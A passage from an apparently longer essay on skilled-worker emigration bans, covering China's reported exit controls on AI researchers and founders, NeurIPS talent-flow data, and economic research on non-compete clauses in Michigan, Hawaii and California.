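The chance of being stopped best distinguishes the ban that held from those that failed. Harsh penalties don't distinguish them, since tens of thousands of Huguenots risked the galleys to leave France. Nor do foreign offers, which were no worse after the Berlin Wall went up than before. People's reasons for leaving probably explain why so many more left France than Britain, but East Germans still had strong reasons to leave in 1962 and very few managed it.

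Most of the support for this conclusion comes from East Germany, where little else changed between July and September 1961. Comparing countries adds only a little, since they differed in almost everything and only one ban held. East Germany also stopped nearly everyone of working age from leaving, so its guards didn't have to pick out skilled workers, which British customs officers had failed to do. Covering the whole population may therefore have mattered as much as guarding the border well. The cases people remember are probably also a biased sample, because a modest rule that kept a few hundred specialists at home would have attracted much less attention than the Berlin Wall.

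The ranking also considers only whether people stayed. A ban that stops nine people in ten keeps most of a country's workforce, but it may do little to protect a technology if someone like Slater is among those who leave.

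## China's travel controls on AI staff

China lets most of its citizens travel and restricts selected people, as Britain tried to do with its artisans. East Germany, by contrast, kept its specialists by stopping nearly everyone at the border. Two separate sets of rules now affect people who work on AI in China. The first is an exit approval system, which covers people because of the work they do. Most public information about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. The second is State Council Order No. 841, a published regulation that lets ministries ban someone from leaving after a breach of the rules on exporting technology. News reports often treat the two as one, but they cover different people, and only the second includes a duty to give reasons.

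### From travel advice to exit approval

The earliest report came at the end of February 2025, when The Wall Street Journal wrote that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. About two weeks later The Information, an American technology site, reported that some staff at DeepSeek could no longer travel freely and that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. DeepSeek had become famous that January for a cheap and capable model. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

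*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that Beijing has long held the passports of some state employees and has now extended the practice to staff at private companies.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported a broader system in which government agencies had begun to require exit approval for people at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek who did advanced AI work and whom the agencies considered strategically important (also published by Bloomberg Law as *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The restrictions covered founders, researchers and executives, but Nusca found it unclear whether officials were choosing them by seniority, role or something else.

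The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says that top engineers and researchers have to hand their passports to their employers under informal restrictions. It says the restrictions began at DeepSeek "earlier this year", meaning 2026, which is hard to reconcile with The Information's March 2025 report unless the article means a later tightening.

In its next report, on 28 September 2026, Bloomberg said officials had told some well-known founders and heads of strategically important companies about wider restrictions. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed permission to go abroad, even for a short trip, and officials planned to add more people over time. According to 黃, Bloomberg also said that the measures do not stop all of these people from travelling and that it is unclear whether they apply to every restricted person's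 family.

The family rule makes sense if officials are worried about approved travellers not coming back. Suppose an engineer gets approval to attend a conference in Vancouver. If her husband and son can travel freely, they can join her there and stay. If they need approval too, she may have to choose between a job in Canada and living with her family. In the formula used earlier for the Huguenots, this raises *C*, the cost of the journey. France took a large deposit from Protestant travellers for much the same reason.

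Nearly all the public information about the approval system comes from Bloomberg. Later articles in English, Chinese, German and Ukrainian mostly summarise its reporting, so they are not independent confirmation. But Bloomberg's two reports, published four months apart, describe the same system, and it resembles the passport custody that Human Rights Watch has documented for Chinese teachers and hospital staff. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the system exists, though the number of people it covers is unknown.

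### Manus

The best-known case involves Manus, a Singapore-based AI company founded in China. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, acquired it for $2 billion. In April 2026 Chinese officials ordered Meta to undo the deal, and they also blocked Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to Nusca. The order surprised observers. The Associated Press story *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (ABC News, 2026) says the deal had apparently raised concern about the transfer of advanced technology.

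Manus's owners had already moved the company's headquarters out of China, but this did not protect the founders once they were inside the country. An exit ban could not have stopped them from travelling if they had stayed in Singapore. Other founders who have moved abroad therefore have reason to think hard before returning to China for business or family reasons.

The Manus ban also came more than three months before the government published Order No. 841, so officials must have had some other power to impose it. They may have used Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013. It lets central government departments stop any citizen who may endanger national security and interests from leaving China, even if that person has not broken a rule.

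### What Order No. 841 allows

Premier Li Qiang signed the order, and the government announced it on 31 July 2026. It has been in force since 15 September. Article 4 sets out three grounds for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving the country, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
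|---|---|---|
| Detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A central government department or a provincial government | Six months to three years from the return to China |
| Breach of rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central government department | Not stated |

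The third ground, the one that matters for AI staff, applies when a person has broken the rules and the breach "may endanger" China's industrial or technological security, even if no harm has occurred. The article does not say that a court or regulator must first have punished the breach, whereas the first ground applies only after a person has served a period of detention. A ministry could therefore presumably decide for itself that an engineer had broken the rules and that the breach was dangerous enough to keep her in China. Immigration officers only carry out the decision.

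The order does not explain why this ground has no fixed term. One possible reason is that the other two periods start from an event with a clear date, while a technology leak may not have one. The danger may also last as long as the technology is valuable, which is hard to predict. The government could still have set a maximum. The Russian law that stopped Arkadiy Bartik from travelling abroad set a maximum of five years, but a ban on a Chinese engineer under the third ground has no end date unless the ministry sets one. Zhou (2026) singles out the missing limit for multinational companies' attention in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a briefing for the law firm DLA Piper.

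Under Article 6, the department that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. The department need not do so if this could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. In that case, border officers tell the traveller only what the department has authorised in its notice to them, so someone might first hear of a ban at the airport, without learning the reason.

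That exception could easily come to cover most AI cases. A ministry that thinks a leak of AI technology endangers the country's technological security can probably also find that explaining the case would affect national security. An order issued under the exception would be hard to justify under the UN Human Rights Committee's standard for limits on the right to leave.

### A lawyer's reading and the approval system

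Song and Guan, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that the order creates no new exit-approval regime. They say that an authority may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and that there has to be a breach. This reading of Article 4 is convincing, since the article mentions no professions or companies.

Bloomberg's sources, however, described a system in which people need approval because of their work. Both accounts can be right if the system rests on something other than Article 4, perhaps the broad power in the 2013 law or an arrangement between officials and employers with no published legal basis.

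The second possibility would matter in practice to the people involved. Writing about public officials, Song and Guan distinguish a formal exit ban from an employer's own approval rules and custody of passports. An official who travels without the employer's approval generally faces internal discipline, and border officers enforce only bans that an authority has formally imposed. If the same distinction holds for a DeepSeek engineer whose passport is in the company safe, nobody has formally forbidden her to leave, but she still can't board a plane. Because there is no formal decision, nobody owes her the written reasons in Article 6, so she may have fewer rights than someone whom a ministry has banned for breaking the law.

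Even the formal rule could affect many people who have no wish to emigrate. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, a portable device or a conversation might count as sending controlled technology abroad. They recommend extra checks when a core team is moving overseas or an employee plans to join a foreign competitor. Before staff in sensitive roles travel, they suggest that companies keep written records and limit what those staff may discuss. A cautious legal department could easily go further and require these staff to get permission before travelling.

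Their list of risks also shows how a person can break the rules without travelling. An engineer in Hangzhou who explains an unpublished training method to a friend in Singapore over a video call may have exported it. An exit ban imposed afterwards punishes her and may stop her from joining the friend's company, but the friend already has the method.

### The October draft list

The scope of the third ground depends on which technologies China controls. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to giving foreigners access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already made public through a paper or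 an open-source release would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the proposal was to prevent misuse.

The draft contains export rules rather than travel rules, but Article 4 connects the two. Each technology on the list creates another way for an engineer to commit a breach that can lead to an exit ban. Because public technology is exempt, the risk falls mainly on people who know things their company has not published, who are also the people a foreign rival would most want to hire.

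China had not yet adopted the final list when AsiaOne reported on it. Until a final list takes effect, anyone exporting the listed technologies must register the export in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is unclear whether failing to register would count as a breach under Article 4.

### The government's reasons

The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), lists the order's aims as standardising exit and entry, protecting travellers' rights, and safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests. The announcement does not mention technology. At a press briefing, officials from the justice and public security ministries and the immigration administration said the order mainly filled gaps in three areas: the safety of Chinese people abroad, the entry of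 foreigners, and the agencies that arrange visas and documents. One aim is to stop criminals from luring Chinese citizens abroad and forcing them to work in online scams.

Outsiders paid more attention to the clause on technology. Trivium, a consultancy, called the rules "another indication of just how serious China is" about keeping key technology and know-how at home. The order's text partly supports the officials, since the export clause is one sentence in nineteen articles, but the clause can still matter a great deal to the few people it covers.

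The week before Order No. 841 took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, tried to calm fears that travel would become harder. It said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to go abroad. That is a fair description of the order but not of the approval system, under which an executive's child may need permission for a school trip to Japan even though nobody suspects the child or the executive of wrongdoing.

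### Where Chinese AI researchers work

The best data on where AI researchers live come from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 conference, defining a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. An earlier project did the same for 2019 and 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 figures.

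| Conference | Authors with a first degree from China | Authors working in China | Authors working in the US | Share of the Chinese-educated authors who work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025 | 57% | 41% | 34% | 69% |

(For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 per cent for the United States and 28 per cent for China. The difference does not change the trend.)

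The approval system that Bloomberg reported in May 2026 cannot have caused any of this, because it came later. The 2025 measures at DeepSeek might have affected a few of the last group of authors, but too few to change an average over thousands of people. The share of Chinese-educated authors working in China rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, before any reports of controls at private AI firms, and by another 12 points over the next three years.

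Ma and Yang suggest that the recent rise is due partly to China's booming AI industry, where graduates can find jobs more easily, and partly to American visa restrictions, which have made it harder to move to the United States, particularly for graduate students in science and engineering. Pay has probably helped too. Ma described salaries at companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

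China's share of the field has also grown partly because it educates more researchers. Chinese-educated researchers working in China rose from about 26 to 39 per cent of all authors. If the proportion who stayed had remained at 57 per cent after 2022, they would have reached about 32 per cent. So about half of the growth came from more of them staying, and the other half came from there being more Chinese graduates.

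The United States, which has no exit controls on its researchers, kept 89 per cent of those it educated, and South Korea kept 77 per cent. China still has more to gain from being a place where people want to work than from stopping them from leaving. Ma told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

### The one-in-thirty figure

Readers could easily misread the study's most quoted number as meaning that hardly any Chinese researchers go home. A New York Times article of 6 October 2026, republished as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), had a summary line stating that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, "only one in China made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported this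 as one researcher who moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America.

The Carnegie study gives the figure as a "balance of talent flows" of 30 to 1, and describes the 2022 ratio as "46 Chinese-origin in U.S. for every 1 U.S.-origin in China". This means that for every 30 people with a Chinese first degree who worked in the United States in 2025, one person with an American first degree worked in China. The ratio compares where people were in a given year, so it includes people who had moved long before, such as someone who moved to California in 2009.

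The study does not separate Chinese researchers who never left from those who went abroad and returned. Yang Zhilin, for example, took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then went back to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The study would count someone with his career simply as a Chinese researcher working in China. The 69 per cent in the table therefore includes returnees as well as people who stayed.

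The fall from 46 to 30 may not mean much either. The 2022 edition used a much smaller sample, and so few American-educated researchers work in China that a handful of people could change the ratio.

The study also reports that China had a "net loss" of 1,729 researchers in 2025. This is almost certainly the number of authors who studied in China minus the number who work there, rather than net emigration during that year. Those groups make up 57 and 41 per cent of the 10,280 authors in the sample. The difference of 16 percentage points is about 1,640 authors, which is consistent with the reported figure given rounding.

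The proportion of Chinese-educated researchers who stayed in China rose, yet their share of the researchers in the United States also rose, by 4 percentage points. Both could happen because the total number of researchers in the United States fell more sharply than the number of Chinese-educated researchers abroad. Out of every 100 authors at the conference, the number who had studied in China and worked outside it fell only slightly, from about 20 in 2022 to about 18 in 2025, while the number working in the United States fell from 46 to 34.

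### People who go home

Measuring how many researchers return to China requires following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang did this for 100 researchers from China who worked or studied at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Because the sample is small, the true share who returned could be from about 5 to 18 per cent.

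Newer graduates may return more often. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers in the student's circle went back. This is one person's impression, but it concerns people at the start of their careers, whereas many of the 87 already had professorships or jobs at large American companies. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou all tried to attract newer graduates by recruiting at NeurIPS. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026), published in June 2026, reported that a growing number were going back. It appeared a week after Bloomberg's report on exit approval, so nearly all the moves it was based on must have happened before that report.

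The ten who went home in the 2019 group were unusually successful. Two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder was Yang Zhilin, whose company has since raised more than a billion dollars and released some of the world's best open models. If the need for exit approval deters even a few people like him from returning, China could lose a good deal.

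### Leaving early or staying abroad

The approval system may change what people do before it applies to them. A 25-year-old engineer unknown to officials can still leave China. If she expects to need permission for every trip once she is senior, she has a reason to go now. East Germans did the same in July 1961. Bloomberg predicted this early choice, and heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warned that the curbs could have the opposite of their intended effect.

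Any rush to leave would take years to show up in career data. IANS makes the same point about recent American visa restrictions and cuts to research funding, noting that many of the people in the 2025 figures chose where to study or work long before. An engineer who wants to leave early also needs somewhere to go. In his first term President Trump restricted the entry of some Chinese graduate students, and according to The New York Times his current administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. If she can't get an American visa, she may go to Singapore instead or stay in China.

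Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects that top researchers and founders will still find ways to move, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs will move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). This is plausible for US visa policy, which is hardest on people without money or connections. China's approval system instead restricts founders and senior researchers, and has so far left students alone. Together, the two countries' policies may slow both groups.

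The effect on researchers who are already abroad may be larger. A Chinese scientist in California considering a senior job at DeepSeek now has to consider that she might need permission to attend a conference, and that her husband and children might need it to visit friends. Many researchers are in her position. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article by Ma, a leaked list showed that half of the original staff of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

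Exit controls could deter as many researchers from returning to China as they stop from leaving, as a rough calculation shows. If the Carnegie sample is representative, about 4,500 authors at the 2025 conference had studied in China and worked elsewhere. At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, around 450 of them would return over six years. Suppose that 500 people in China need approval to leave, and that this requirement deters one in ten of the returnees, or 45 people. (Both the 500 and the one in ten are invented.) The controls would have to stop 45 people from emigrating, nearly one in ten of the 500, to make up for that loss. If most of the 500 would stay anyway, which seems likely when their pay is close to Silicon Valley's, China could end up with fewer researchers than if it had let them travel.

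The answer changes under other assumptions. If the controls deter only one returning researcher in a hundred, they would have to retain just four or five people to offset the loss, which they probably do. China might also care more about one particular DeepSeek engineer than about several returning professors. The result depends most on how strongly people abroad react, which nobody has measured.

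The age at which people leave China would be a better measure of the controls' effect than conference papers. If the controls are driving people out early, more Chinese engineers should emigrate in their twenties, before they are important enough to need permission, and fewer in their thirties. If they are discouraging people abroad from returning, returns should fall most among senior researchers, who would expect to need approval as soon as they arrived. Conference papers are less informative because many of the founders and executives who need approval write few of them, and some companies publish little of their best work. A rise in the share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China would also be hard to interpret, because better jobs, stricter American visas and confiscated passports would all increase it.

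## What non-compete clauses have done to mobility and invention

Economists know much more about the effects of non-compete clauses than about those of China's travel controls, because each American state decides how far to enforce the clauses and some have changed their rules. Researchers can therefore compare states that changed their laws with states that did not. Most estimates find that enforceable clauses reduce departures by between 8 and 20 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for the closing of the Berlin border.

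### How a clause keeps someone in a job

Employers can use confidentiality agreements to protect their secrets, but they can rarely tell whether a former engineer has broken one. They can easily find out where she works, so a non-compete clause forbids the job itself. Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, a review of the research, point out that this also stops her from using skills she had before the employer hired her. One speech-recognition specialist with a doctorate and twenty years in the field estimated that eighteen months with her last employer had added perhaps 2 per cent to what she knew, but because of her non-compete clause she ended up doing data entry.

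She was one of 52 inventors in speech recognition whom Marx interviewed. Among those who had signed a clause and then changed jobs, a quarter left the industry, a much higher share than among those who had not signed. No employer had sued any of those who left. They acted because they thought they might be sued, much as the threat of the galleys frightened far more Huguenots than were ever sent to row in them.

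Non-compete clauses also deter rivals from hiring. A $500,000 lawsuit is a small expense for a multinational but could drain a start-up's funds. After Michigan began to enforce the clauses, inventors who changed jobs there were more likely to join large firms. A rich rival can also pay for a worker's release or wait until the worker can start. Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company, paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive whom Nortel wanted as its own chief executive. Google hired Vic Gundotra from Microsoft and waited a year for him to start.

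Many companies use non-compete clauses that no court would uphold. The economist Mark Garmaise studied executives at large listed companies and found that 58 per cent of the Californian firms in his sample used such clauses, although California's courts have refused to enforce them for well over a century. The way people come to sign helps explain this. In a survey of 1,029 engineers that Marx and Fleming describe, barely three in ten of those with a clause had heard about it when they got the job offer. Nearly half first saw it on or after their first day at work, when they had already turned down any other offers. By then they could hardly bargain for extra pay in return, and few were likely to consult a lawyer.

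### Michigan, 1985

Michigan banned non-compete clauses in 1905. In March 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, in an antitrust reform that removed a batch of older laws. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, read more than twenty pages of legislative analysis and found no mention of non-compete clauses. A Michigan lawyer, Louis Rabaut, told them, "We backed our way into it." Other lawyers noticed within months and began to advertise the change. In 1987 the legislature added a rule, backdated to 1985, that the clauses had to be reasonable, but it did not restore the ban.

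Michigan is a useful case because its legislators allowed non-compete clauses by accident. If they had done so because local companies were losing engineers, a later change in departures might have had the same cause as the law. The inventors affected did not expect the change in the law.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming followed the patents of 98,468 inventors from 1960 to 2006. These were all the inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in ten states that refused to enforce non-compete clauses throughout the period. The researchers counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. Michigan inventors' rate of moving levelled off in the 1980s but did not fall, while the rate in the other states kept rising. The measured effect is the gap that this created between the two rates.

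The size of that gap depends on who is counted. In the 2008 draft, it is 19.8 per cent for inventors outside the car industry. In their later review, Marx and Fleming give a fall of 8.1 per cent for Michigan inventors. The method also misses people who changed jobs and never patented again.

The law reduced mobility more among specialized inventors, both those whose patents were concentrated in one technology and those whose work built mainly on their employer's own earlier patents. A general programmer can take a job at a bank or a hospital without breaking a non-compete clause, but nearly every company that wants a speech-recognition scientist competes with her current employer.

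Rabaut scored the enforceability of non-compete clauses in Michigan at 1 out of 10 before the 1985 change, 8 just after it, and later between 4 and 6 as judges tired of these cases. He also said that employers liked having a "hiring shield" but came to realise they had lost a "hiring sword", because other companies' clauses stopped them from recruiting.

### Inventors who left the state

A non-compete clause that is enforceable in one state can be unenforceable in another. In 1998 a California court refused to enforce a Maryland company's clause against an employee who had taken a job in California. Recruiters in states that don't enforce these clauses advertise the fact. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) describe an engineer in New York who accepted an offer from a rival with an office nearby. When his old employer threatened to sue, the rival moved the job to California.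 The engineer said the clause "is the only reason I'm working in California today".

To find out whether this happened on a larger scale, they used patents to measure how often inventors changed employers and moved to a state that did not enforce non-compete clauses. They matched Michigan inventors with similar ones in the ten comparison states for the years 1975 to 1996.

| Inventors | Michigan, before and after 1985 | Comparison states, before and after 1985 |
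|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24% → 0.32% | 0.20% → 0.13% |
| More highly cited half | 0.27% → 0.31% | 0.26% → 0.10% |
| Half with more collaborators | 0.21% → 0.51% | 0.29% → 0.20% |

The rate in Michigan doubled relative to the comparison states. The increase was larger among inventors whose patents others often cited, and larger still among those who had worked with many colleagues. These are the inventors rivals are most likely to know about and want.

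The result held even without the moves to California, so good weather and Silicon Valley do not explain it. Inventors in Ohio, a neighbouring state with similar economic troubles, showed no such pattern. Companies also did not start transferring more of their own inventors out of Michigan. This is consistent with the clauses being the cause, because a transfer within a company does not break one.

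These results still call for caution because the percentages are tiny, and the averages for the matched sample imply only about fifty moves in all. The contrast for highly cited inventors also comes mostly from a fall in departures from other states, particularly California and Connecticut. When Marx, Singh and Fleming left those two states out, highly cited inventors in Michigan still became more likely to leave while those in the comparison states did not, but this result is based on even fewer people.

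It is also unclear whether Michigan lost more inventors in total. Only about a fifth of the moves out of Michigan between 1975 and 2005 went to states that did not enforce non-compete clauses, while most went to states that did, such as Ohio and Indiana. Relative to the comparison states, the odds of a move to a non-enforcing state rose to about 2.14 times their earlier level, and the odds of a move to an enforcing state fell to about 0.71 times theirs. Weighting these changes by each group's share of moves gives a rough estimate of 0.2 × 2.14 + 0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 1.0, so the total outflow may have hardly changed. Marx, Singh and Fleming do report that arrivals did not make up for the inventors who left. The evidence that the law changed who left and where they went is stronger than the evidence that it changed how many left.

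### Hawaii, 2015

Hawaii made the opposite change. From 1 July 2015 it banned non-compete clauses in new contracts, but only at technology businesses. Its legislators argued that, because Hawaii is a group of islands, a non-compete clause leaves engineers few other places to work, so skilled people move away.

Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Locked In?*, used payroll records from spring 2013 to early 2017 to measure how far technology workers in Hawaii diverged from the state's other workers after the non-compete ban. They then subtracted the same divergence in other states. The comparison within Hawaii removes anything that affected the state's whole economy, such as a good year for tourism, and the subtraction removes anything that affected the technology industry everywhere.

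Before Hawaii banned non-compete clauses for technology workers, about 9.1 per cent of them left their employer each quarter. The ban raised that share by about one percentage point, or 11 per cent. Pay rose by 4.2 per cent for new hires and by an average of 0.7 per cent across all technology workers. The smaller rise in average pay is not surprising, since people already in their jobs were still bound by their old contracts and most were not renegotiating.

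Much of the gain was short-lived. New hires earned about 5.5 per cent more in the first year after the ban but only 1.7 per cent more in the following nine months, and by then the effect on average pay had almost vanished. The increase in departures also shrank, though less. Perhaps the ban released people who had been waiting to leave, or perhaps other industries in Hawaii caught up. The records also count dismissals as departures. Results from one small state are also limited evidence for a general rule.

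Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore also followed technology workers in 30 states from 1991 to 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforceability, a worker had held 8 per cent fewer jobs and earned 4.6 per cent less in total than a similar worker in a state that did not enforce the clauses. Workers in states where the clauses were easier to enforce were also more likely to move to another state and stay in the same industry, which supports the finding from Michigan.

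Non-compete clauses don't lower everyone's pay. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite studies in which doctors and chief executives with these clauses earned more in states that enforced them strictly, although Garmaise found that executives earned less. Chief executives usually have a lawyer to negotiate their contracts, unlike an engineer who finds a clause in her first-day paperwork.

### The case for clauses

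Employers say they could not afford to train people or buy them good equipment if those people could leave for a rival the next day. Suppose a company spends $100,000 teaching an engineer a new process, which makes her work worth an extra $60,000 a year to it. The company loses $40,000 if she leaves after one year but gains $20,000 if she stays for two. If it expects her to leave early, it will not teach her, even though the training would have been worth its cost. A non-compete clause that keeps her for the second year solves the problem. Economists call the problem *hold-up*, because once the company has spent the money, she can threaten to leave unless it gives her a larger share of the gain.

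*The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2018) provides some of the best evidence for this argument. Jeffers used the career histories of 52 million LinkedIn members and eight changes in state law, seven of them court rulings. When non-compete clauses became easier to enforce, employee departures fell by 8 per cent overall and by 17 per cent in jobs that depend heavily on knowledge. Companies that relied on such jobs then invested more in buildings and equipment, by about $8,000 to $10,000 a year for every $100,000 of capital they had. A company has more reason to buy expensive computers if it expects to keep the people who can use them.

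But 17 per cent fewer new companies started in the same industries. Jeffers estimated that listed companies invested roughly $2 million more for each new company lost. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the missing companies would have become, which no data set records. Both effects remain in the published version of the paper (Jeffers 2024).

There is less evidence on training. Smith School of Business' *Should Non-Compete Agreements Be Non-Starters?* describes research in which non-compete clauses encouraged employers to train staff but also kept people in jobs that did not suit them, partly because buying out a contract was expensive.

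Employees also invest in their own skills, and a non-compete clause may discourage them from doing so. Garmaise pointed out that a manager has less reason to acquire a skill he cannot take to another company. He examined changes in the law in Florida, Texas and Louisiana. Where the clauses were easier to enforce, executives stayed longer, earned less and received more of their pay as salary. Their companies also invested less per employee, which he attributed to the managers' weaker incentives.

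Studies agree that the enforceability of non-compete clauses affects investment, but they disagree on how. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found an increase in research spending but not in equipment spending, the reverse of Jeffers's result. Shi (2023), in *Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts*, compared companies whose managers had non-compete clauses with companies whose managers did not.

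| | Buildings and equipment | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Garmaise | Lower, per employee | Lower |
| Jeffers | Higher at knowledge-intensive companies | No effect |
| Johnson and colleagues | No effect | 10.4% higher |
| Shi | No difference | Higher |

Some of this difference comes from how the studies measured investment. Garmaise divided it by the number of employees, and Jeffers divided it by the company's capital. When Jeffers used Garmaise's measure, she found no clear effect in either direction. The studies also use different changes in the law and different years. Non-compete clauses seem to encourage some kind of investment, but it is unclear which kind.

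Shi also asked whether the extra investment outweighs the loss from moves that don't happen. In her model, a clause mainly lets the old employer charge for a manager's release, rather than stopping her from leaving. Suppose that a manager is worth $300,000 a year to her present company and $400,000 to a rival. Without a clause, she moves, and she and the rival share the extra $100,000. With one, her old company can demand most of that sum, as Motorola presumably did from Nortel. If it demands too much, she stays at the company where she is worth less. Shi found that employers demand more than is good for the economy, and that the best policy on managers' non-competes is close to a ban.

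### Patents

Johnson and colleagues found that more enforceable clauses were associated with fewer inventions, although one might expect more if the clauses lead companies to spend more on research. They used an index that scores each state's enforceability every year from 1991 to 2014. The law changed 73 times in that period, and nine in ten of the changes came from court decisions. In Virginia in 2002, for example, a judge held that an employer who asks existing staff to sign a clause must give them something in return beyond letting them keep their jobs.

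The study compared states that changed their non-compete law with 11 that never did. It weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, so that trivial patents counted for little. An average increase in enforceability reduced patents by 16 to 18 per cent, and the effect grew over ten years. By the study's estimate, a 10 per cent rise in the cost of research would have about the same effect. This is surprisingly large, since the average change moved a state by only 8 points on a 100-point scale. The main estimate leaves out California, Washington and Vermont because their patenting trends were so unusual that no other state made a good comparison, but including them does not weaken the result.

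Fewer patents need not mean fewer inventions, because a company whose staff cannot leave may keep an invention secret rather than patent it. To check for this, Johnson and colleagues looked at drugs and medical devices, which companies nearly always patent because rivals can copy them easily. Patents fell there too, although the estimate was imprecise. They also found almost no increase in the number of listed companies that reported having valuable trade secrets. An article in ProMarket adds that companies did not shift from patenting processes, which are easy to hide, to patenting products, which are not.

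Inventors might also have moved their work to another state, which would hurt the first state but not the country. To test this, Johnson and colleagues followed whole technologies instead of states. Patenting fell nationally in technologies that had been concentrated in states where clauses became more enforceable. The researchers estimate that if every state made an average-sized increase in enforceability at once, patents would fall by 23 per cent. They reached the same conclusions in their latest revision of the paper, in January 2026.

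Two other economists, Reinmuth and Rockall, got a similar answer using a different record of the legal changes. *Innovation through Labor Mobility* (2024) puts the fall in patents at 13 per cent. *Protect or Prevent?*, their slides from August 2025, also rejects the idea that companies were merely patenting less of what they invented. But the two teams disagree about which companies were most affected. Johnson and colleagues found an effect about twice as large for start-ups as for other companies, while Reinmuth and Rockall found it mainly among established ones.

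### California and Silicon Valley

California's rule, which dates from 1872 and is now section 16600 of its business code, voids every contract that stops someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the cluster of computer companies around Boston. The sociologist AnnaLee Saxenian had credited the Valley's success to its culture, in which engineers changed jobs often and took what they had learned with them. Gilson thought this culture grew out of the law. Engineers in Massachusetts could not move so freely because their employers could enforce non-compete clauses, and over time each region developed habits that suited its law.

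The main objection is that the two regions differed in many other ways. Even the lawsuits people cite against Route 128 may have had little to do with non-compete clauses. Data General, one of its leading companies, repeatedly sued competitors and former employees to protect confidential information. The IPKat (2016), a blog on intellectual property law, argues that these cases sound at least as much like disputes over trade secrets. California also protects trade secrets, so a Californian company could have brought similar cases.

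Early data did not establish whether non-compete law affected mobility. In 2006, the economists Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that people in California's computer industry changed jobs unusually often, but they did not find this in the state's other industries. If California's non-compete law alone were responsible, mobility should have been high in those industries too. The economists said local culture might be the reason.

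Evidence from Michigan and Hawaii has since made part of Gilson's argument more credible by showing that changing the law changes how often people move. Marx and Fleming describe a study which found that venture capital produced more patents, companies and jobs in states that did not enforce non-compete clauses, even when California was excluded.

None of this shows that banning non-compete clauses can create a Silicon Valley. Alaska, North Dakota, Oklahoma and West Virginia all restricted the clauses throughout the period of the Michigan studies, but none became a centre of technology. Michigan had a ban for eighty years. Some 500 companies entered its young car industry before 1915, but a few giants came to dominate it while the ban was still in force. California also had universities, investors and a great deal of military spending, and the freedom to change jobs probably made these more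 productive. This claim is weaker than Gilson's, but the evidence can support it.

### One employer's staff and a region's skill

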